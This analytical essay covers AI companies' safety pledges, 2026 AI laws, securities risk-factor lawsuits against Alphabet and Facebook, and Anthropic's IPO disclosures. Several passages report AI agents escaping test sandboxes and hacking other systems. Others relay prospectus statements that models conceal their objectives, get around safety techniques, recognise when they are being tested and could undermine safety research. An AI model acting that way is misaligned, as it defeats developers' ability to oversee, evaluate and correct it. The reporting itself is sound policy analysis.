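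A further problem with reasoning from one company's small contribution is that every company can do it. Suppose each of six developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4%. If one developer stops, the total falls only to 9.6%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points, and all six continue for that reason.

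Anthropic partly addressed this by promising more disclosure, so a promise to admit risks has in effect replaced part of its promise to stop. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and an outside trust must approve the report.

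### OpenAI and its first Critical model

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 version dropped the medium category, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. The 2023 limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk and instead addressed it through its terms of service and monitoring.

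OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a competitor releasing a similar model at 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to 4.

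OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, put its largest planned run on hold and imposed its strictest security on all work with Astra. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for a release.

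Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. It set new requirements, and much of the work on Astra was still on hold on 18 August. But some Astra training was going ahead by then, and the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare the new requirements with. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still saying that it would. The pause also followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, so it cannot be attributed to the framework alone.

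Even basic facts about how a company carries out its framework can be hard to establish. In 2023 OpenAI assigned the technical work for its framework to a dedicated Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

| Framework | When the company promises to stop | Effect of a careless rival |
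|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2025 | When neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim ones are ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors are safer | No promise to stop |
| OpenAI, 2025 | At the Critical threshold, until it specifies safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |

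### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. This makes a previously voluntary commitment legally binding. Developers still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. They may also change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can still legally rewrite a pledge it would otherwise break.

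SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a chief executive called a model safe while internal tests showed otherwise, the company could face a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and carries much larger fines.

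| Law | Which developers or models | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same scale as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act, European Union | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

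The American fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest developer that SB 53 covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation. The bill that New York's legislature first passed had fines ten times as high. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

Counting training operations may also miss important models. California uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

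SB 53's reporting duty missed the most serious incident of its first year. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its models broke out. A report would in any case have gone to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong but said that the work was unfinished. (California sued OpenAI over the incident in November all the same.)

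EU law specifies more of the safety work itself. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duties another way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month.

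The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. If it does, the companies' own admissions will have helped start an enforcement case. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act, so the investigations could also clarify whether the Act covers it.

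### Deception and negligence

Older laws can also apply to pledges. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Since the late 1990s, it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which were also voluntary. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

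Exact safety pledges are easier to challenge than vague ones. "We care deeply about safety" is too vague for a court to call false, but a regulator can easily check whether Anthropic has kept its promise to publish a risk report every three to six months. Predictions and plans fall in between, because a company that sincerely meant to pause and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. An email showing that managers never intended to keep the promise would greatly help a regulator's case. The regulator would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, which may be hard because many people who use a chatbot to write emails have never heard of AI Safety Levels.

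A developer can be liable for negligence even if it never made a safety pledge. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards have some legal force, because American courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a lack of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If most frontier developers screen requests for help with weapons, a developer that doesn't will struggle to defend itself, whatever its own framework contains. Even if they all stop screening, a court may decide that the whole industry is careless.

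### The pledges of late 2026

On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

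The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in at least one respect, because it sets deadlines that a company can visibly miss, such as having an auditor by 1 January. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what "empowering" a safety team might mean. Oddly, though, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor has some influence over how strict the audit will be. The accord is also still voluntary. A better test of its force will come when an auditor finds a serious problem and the company has to decide whether to delay a release.

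Two developers have already given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These embedded evaluators can see whether a company follows its framework, whereas Wang and colleagues could only infer this from what the company published. The evaluators still depend on the company for access, and neither company has said that an evaluator could stop a release.

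The proposals on capability limits are at an earlier stage. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

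Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The limit would encourage developers to stop just short of it and then make their models more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

By publishing the figures, Anthropic let competitors see some of its progress. Neither company has given up anything else yet. An effective limit would need a number, someone other than the developers to measure it, and a consequence for exceeding it. It would also need enough signatories that the clauses about careless rivals in both companies' frameworks did not apply. But the proposal does at least address Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its promise to pause unilaterally.

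### Do enforceable pledges make companies promise less?

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, the company's lawyers will want a framework that is hard to break. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents give some support to this objection. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its duties under California and EU law, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not designed to meet every regulatory requirement. The state can most easily enforce the compliance document, so a company has reason to keep its more ambitious promises in the other one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements limits this tactic because it covers what a company says about catastrophic risk anywhere.

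The timing fits the objection less well. Anthropic's big rewrite came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic had its footnote about rivals by that May. California did not enact SB 53 until September 2025. KQED also cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Competition explains that pattern without any help from the law, and it is the reason the companies themselves give. (They would be unlikely to advertise a fear of fines.)

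A weaker pledge can also prevent more harm than a strict one if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a strict pledge would prevent 10 units of harm, but the company abandons it half the time because it becomes expensive. It then prevents 5 units on average. An enforceable pledge that would prevent only 6 units prevents 5.4 on average if the company keeps it nine times out of ten. If lawyers weaken the enforceable pledge so that it would prevent only 3 units, it prevents less harm than the strict one.

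Legislators can stop companies from weakening their safety frameworks by deciding what the frameworks must contain. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and in 2026 that risk appeared as one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. SB 53 gives companies much more freedom over what their frameworks contain, so it is more open to the objection that companies can weaken their own commitments.

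Plaintiffs can also still find old pledges. Anthropic keeps every earlier version of its policy on its website, including the 2023 footnote in which it refused to treat rivals' recklessness as an excuse. Breaking an internal rule, let alone one the company has since withdrawn, does not prove negligence. But a jury deciding what a careful developer would have done could read what Anthropic thought in 2023, before it had much to lose by pausing.

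## Risk factors in court: Alphabet and Facebook

Safety pledges are mostly voluntary, but a company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors what could harm it, in passages of its securities filings called risk factors. Investors can sue if the company warns them too little, and the company can defeat a lawsuit by showing that its warning was good enough.

### What a risk factor must contain

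Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) list of required disclosures, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky to buy. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. The company must explain how each risk affects it. It must also use plain English and, in a prospectus, put the risk factors near the front, according to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of up to two pages, according to myctrl.tools' *17 CFR 229.105(b)*.

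In 2020 the SEC changed its risk-factor disclosure rule to cover "material factors" instead of the "most significant factors". The National Law Review reported that the SEC expected more tailored disclosure and fewer generic risks. The lists stayed long because companies' incentives hadn't changed. If a remote danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring and a lawsuit over its omission would cost $10 million, leaving it out costs the company $10,000 on average, while including it takes an hour of a lawyer's time.

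The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in February 2026 that companies should not have to list "nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that he and a senior colleague suggested standardised baseline risks as one solution. Atkins asked for public comments by 13 April in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. Standard wording would shorten filings, but if it covered AI, a developer could give the usual warning without admitting anything about its own models.

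### When a warning protects the company

Courts had begun to accept risk warnings as a defense before Congress wrote that defense into law. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a forecast does not mislead investors if the company includes a suitable warning with it. Lexis Practice Advisor calls this a well-established principle behind the use of risk factors. In the best-known case, from 1993, investors who had bought $675 million of bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino lost their suit. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also explained at length why it might not.

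In 1995, Congress added a statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements that come with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make results differ from those predicted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied it to Twitter in 2022. Twitter had told investors that it would improve an advertising product gradually and was "not there yet". It knew about a software bug in the product and did not mention it, but the court still held that the safe harbour covered its statements about the plan.

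The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits under securities law, so it does not stop the SEC from suing or protect a company against claims by people its product injures. It also excludes initial public offerings, so a company such as Anthropic, which filed for one in 2026, has to rely on the older doctrine for its prospectus.

Neither shield covers a misleading statement about the present. In 1996, a New York judge explained why with the example of a hiker who tells a companion to walk slowly because there might be a ditch ahead, while knowing the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

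### Alphabet and the three-year bug

In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that for three years had let outside developers collect details users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it couldn't find out who had misused the data, but it estimated that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people. According to the investors' complaint, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure "almost guarantees" that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. Pichai and Larry Page, who ran the parent company, Alphabet, allegedly decided not to disclose the bug.

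Alphabet had warned in its last annual report that concerns about privacy "could damage our reputation". In its quarterly report that April, it told investors that there had been "no material changes to our risk factors", and it repeated this in July. In October the Wall Street Journal revealed the bug and the decision to hide it, and Alphabet's share price fell by about $76 over three days. Rhode Island, which had invested its public employees' pension money in Alphabet, sued the same week.

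The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, wrote that warning of risks that "could" or "may" occur can mislead a reasonable investor when the company knows those risks have already occurred. Alphabet objected that it had fixed the bug before it filed the reports. Ikuta replied that the bug still threatened a business built on trust, because users and regulators could react badly when they found out. She also found that the investors had alleged enough to suggest that Page knew about the bug and that Alphabet deliberately left it out.

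The court let the dismissal stand for ten other statements. Investors generally can't sue over vague optimism or aspirations, and Ikuta noted that they know how to discount such statements. An AI developer's assurance that it puts safety first would probably fall into this category, as it would under consumer protection law.

Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors have to cover past events, and told it that six appeals courts were split on the question. The Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, so no jury decided whether it had deceived anyone.

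### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook had a better argument than Alphabet because newspapers had already reported part of the story when it filed its risk factors. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 250,000 people took it, but Kogan collected data on more than 30 million, mostly friends of the quiz takers who had never agreed to it. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data to score American voters by personality.

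The investors' complaint details what Facebook knew. Employees called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy" in September 2015 and asked for an investigation. In November the company paid Kogan to give staff a presentation on what he had learned from the data. In December, after the Guardian wrote about the scheme, a Facebook executive told Cambridge Analytica that it had broken the rules. Kogan revealed in June 2016 that he had shared more data than Facebook thought, and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive then refused to certify that all of it had been deleted.

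In February 2017 Facebook warned in its annual report that improper access to users' data "could harm our business and reputation and diminish our competitive position". The report did not mention Cambridge Analytica. When the full story about Cambridge Analytica came out in March 2018, Facebook's shares lost nearly 18% of their value in a week, or more than $100 billion.

In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let the investors' claim over this warning proceed in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*. The majority held that Facebook had presented improper access as purely hypothetical "when that exact risk had already transpired". The warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not know how much its reputation would suffer, because the misuse had already happened. The earlier articles did not defeat the claim, because Facebook had told reporters only that it was investigating and had not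 confirmed any wrongdoing.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He thought the sentence was true because he read it as a warning about damage to Facebook's business, which had not yet occurred. A restaurant that knows there are rats in its kitchen might similarly write, "Rats in our kitchen could harm our reputation." Under Bumatay's reading, this is accurate until customers find out, but under the majority's it is misleading because a reader would assume there were no rats.

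The majority's reading is closer to how most people would understand the sentence. But Bumatay also worried that, in practice, companies would have to disclose every bad thing that had ever happened to them. The materiality test should prevent this in most cases, although a company can't always tell in advance which incident a court will consider important. Bumatay also pointed out that Alphabet had a memo predicting the consequences and had told investors that nothing had changed. The majority answered that its Alphabet ruling depended on the bug, not the memo.

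Facebook also invoked the safe harbour. It had disclosed that viruses and hacking "have occurred on our systems in the past". But nobody had hacked Facebook to get this data, and the Ninth Circuit held that such broad language did not meaningfully warn investors of a problem the company already knew about.

The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without ruling on it, which left the Ninth Circuit's decision in force. That decision binds federal courts in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters.

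The latest ruling is the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Facebook had argued that it made no sense to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Judge Edward Davila replied that the whole purpose of such filings is to inform the market. He let the claim over the risk factors continue, but only for the original misuse of the data. The investors could not use the warning to sue over Cambridge Analytica's later use of the data, or over Facebook's sharing of data with favoured companies, because they had not pressed those arguments on appeal. They first sued in March 2018, and almost eight years later they had yet to reach a trial or a settlement.

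The SEC acted much faster. In 2019 it accused Facebook of presenting data misuse as hypothetical when it knew misuse had happened. Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the charge.

### How companies can describe past incidents

Under these decisions, an AI developer whose agents have already escaped from a test environment can't safely tell investors only that its models "could" escape.

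After the Alphabet decision, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to add a disclaimer that a listed risk may already have materialised. The disclaimer is easy to add, but a court might give it little weight, since a general remark about past hacking did not help Facebook. A more direct disclosure worked for Tesla. Investors accused it of hiding production problems behind warnings about the future, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because Tesla had acknowledged that it was already having challenges of that kind.

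The company's safest course is therefore to describe the incident. That leaves investors with less to complain about, but it also gives everyone else a dated, confirmed account of what its product did. Someone harmed by a later escape could use that account as evidence that the company knew about the specific danger. Securities law can thus lead a company to replace a vague admission with a precise one, though it does not require the company to make the product safer.

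### Silence and opinions

A company can sometimes avoid the problem by not raising the subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a subsidiary of Macquarie stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that new international shipping rules were about to make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss the rules in its filings, and its shares fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were giving up storage space. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), the anti-fraud rule in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure silence, even if another SEC rule required the disclosure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake, who tells his parents a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

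Under this rule, a developer that never mentions safety tests doesn't have to disclose that a model failed one. But if it boasts about the tests the model passed, leaving out the failure could be misleading. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has less freedom to stay silent, because Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, omits required facts. Investors usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

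Much of what AI developers tell investors about catastrophic risk is opinion, such as a belief that their safeguards are adequate. The Supreme Court addressed statements of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. As one example, the Court described a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

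Suppose a developer writes, "We believe that we can keep our models under control." If the managers believe this and the models later escape, the mistake alone does not make them liable. An investor would have a much stronger case if the safety team had told the managers a week before the statement that it had no way to control the models. But expert opinion is rarely unanimous, and the Court noted that a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion.

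### Do investors learn anything from risk factors?

In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell and co-authors (2014) found that risk factors were not pure boilerplate in annual reports from the first years after the SEC made the section compulsory in 2005. Riskier companies wrote more about risk and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. Investors also seemed to use the information when judging how risky a company was. However, a long list of risks from a risky company partly reflects what investors could already see.

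Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, measured yearly changes in the number of sentences about risk in companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When a company added such sentences, its share price became more volatile around and after the filing, trading increased, and analysts' forecasts diverged more. The warnings apparently made investors less certain about the company. But the link was weaker when a company's disclosures differed from those of its industry, which is odd if investors value company-specific information.

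Specific wording seems to make risk factors more useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to measure how much of each risk-factor section consisted of names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money. By this measure, "an outage at our Ohio data centre cost $4 million in March" scores far higher than "outages could affect our results". When sections were more specific, the market reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks.

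Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen's *Lazy Prices* (2020) suggests that investors miss a lot of what they could read. It compared each quarterly and annual report from 1995 to 2014 with the company's previous one. Most companies repeat much of the earlier text, so a substantial rewrite often signals bad news. Share prices barely moved when the rewritten filings came out, but those companies did worse over the following months. A portfolio that bought companies whose filings changed little and bet against those whose filings changed a lot earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk, or more than 22% a year. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

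These results are compatible because risk factors contain real information that some investors act on at once, while many others don't notice when the text changes. A new sentence in an AI developer's latest filing is therefore probably more revealing than a frightening one that has been there for years. But the studies covered ordinary business risks familiar to investors, and none tested warnings of catastrophe.

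The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to their reputation, which 38% mentioned. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025), a study of more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. This figure is lower than the Conference Board's partly because the study included many smaller companies.

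The additional mentions did not add much detail. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, and that many passages were generic or gave few details about how the company would reduce the risk. Most of these companies also only use AI, so the risks they disclose, such as a supermarket's chatbot insulting customers, are not admissions that they are building something dangerous.

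### Who can sue

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company misled the market about something material, on purpose or with extreme recklessness, in connection with buying or selling shares, and that the investor relied on the deception and lost money because of it. A Google+ user whose private data leaked but who owned no Alphabet shares had no claim under this law, however badly Alphabet misled the market. Likewise, an investor suit over what ExxonMobil told the market about climate change concerns the value of the shares, not the damage to the climate.

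People harmed by a company have to use other laws. A New Mexico jury found that Meta, formerly Facebook, had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In 2026 a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case concerned what Meta had told the public, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

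| Who brought the case | What it was about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet investors | Hidden Google+ bug | $350 million settlement, 2024 |
| Google+ users | Exposure of their data | $7.5 million settlement, 2020 |
| SEC | Facebook's hypothetical risk factor | $100 million penalty, 2019 |
| Facebook users | Sharing of their data with outsiders | $725 million settlement, 2022 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Facebook's broken privacy order | $5 billion penalty, 2019 |
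| New Mexico | Meta's statements to the public | $25 billion ruling, 2026 |

Alphabet paid its investors almost 47 times as much as it paid the users whose data it had exposed. This difference shows that the two groups measure harm differently. Investors could point to a fall in the share price, while few Google+ users could show that the bug had caused them any loss. The gap does not mean that investors always do better, since Facebook's users settled while its investors were still arguing over their complaint.

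An investor settlement also comes from the company or its insurers, so current shareholders bear part of the cost of compensating earlier ones. It can still make managers more honest, because they don't want to explain a $350 million payment to the board. But a company can avoid this kind of liability by describing the danger fully and carrying on. If a developer told investors that its next model might kill a million people, and that an earlier one had already killed ten, those who bought shares anyway would have little basis to sue, and the victims' families could not sue under this law.

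## Anthropic's 2026 share offering

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Within a month it had sold $93.5 billion of shares. Its leaders had previously given such warnings in essays and interviews. The State of AI, an industry news site, wrote that the subject had been "unusually cheap" for them there because it made the company look responsible. Investors could sue if the warning in the prospectus misled them, so Anthropic's leaders had to word it with that in mind.

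### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing (28%). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that this 69,800-word section covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

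The law requires companies to disclose only the risks to their shares, which explains why Anthropic presented the dangers of AI as risks to its business. It warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and listed the possible results as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and harm to its reputation. It also warned that an accident at another developer could damage its business by turning the public and regulators against the whole industry.

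Anthropic's more unusual disclosures concern how well it understands its own models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore undermine that research or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

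Anthropic was blunter about testing in a September draft, where it wrote that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report. In the draft, Anthropic also described the returns on safety spending as unclear and gave no figure for that spending.

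Anthropic also disclosed past problems. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, lists models that escaped testing, an open Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible liability for what AI agents do. After the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, Anthropic would have had difficulty describing an escape that had already happened as something that "could" happen.

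Shareholders should also care about the warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, because Anthropic would have to pay an uninsured loss itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion, and the November share sales raised about $118 billion more before fees, for a total of about $249 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so one such disaster could use up all of that money. Victims might also have to compete for it with Anthropic's suppliers, since Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power.

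### Candour or understatement?

Reuters thought that few, if any, public companies had ever warned that their technology might cause human extinction. Nolan called the risk factors perhaps the wildest of any company trying to go public, and noted that Anthropic acknowledged the concern exists even "within our organization".

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, read the same document and reached nearly the opposite view. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. His point about the passive voice is supported by Anthropic's statement that the danger was greatest if AI systems were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" largely on their own. A developer such as Anthropic would be the one allowing it, but the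 sentence does not mention developers.

Anthropic's sentence about existential risk gives no probability or date, but the company's staff are more direct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger said in September, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He gave a probability and a decade, though he stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned the same month that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

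The prospectus also describes a business plan that is hard to reconcile with its warnings. By Mowshowitz's account, the plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Anthropic wrote in the September draft that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. Amodei had just published a long essay calling for the industry to pace itself, and ten days after the essay Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

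Both readings are partly right because they rest on different passages. The prospectus is much blander about extinction than Anthropic's employees are in public, but it is more precise about testing and concealment than AI executives usually are on podcasts. A company that only wanted to look ordinary would have been tempted to leave out the passages on testing and concealment.

Even the exact passages are weak evidence of sincerity, because careful lawyers would have included them whatever Amodei believed. In terms of Spence's model, an alarmed company and an indifferent one would write much the same risk factors if they used the same law firm. The warning could still have been costly if it had scared off buyers.

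### How the shares traded

Anthropic's public admissions of catastrophic risk did not visibly create accountability in its share offering. On 10 November Anthropic planned to raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion. The banks then used their option to buy more. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that it and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public for $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price.

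Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The same number of shares would be worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which matches a headline carried that day on Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. Google Finance's own figure was $1.27 trillion, probably because it left out shares that staff and others had yet to receive. The shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI.

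The shares lost that gain within days. The price closed below $83 on 24 November, Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, and touched $73.85 that week. It then recovered, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) that by 4 December the shares were on their seventh daily rise in a row.

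| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the offer price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | – | Anthropic |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% | Constantin |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 | +17% | Stan |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% | Faridi |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | AiSeek |
| 4 December, during trading | $123.93 | +49% | 第一财经 |

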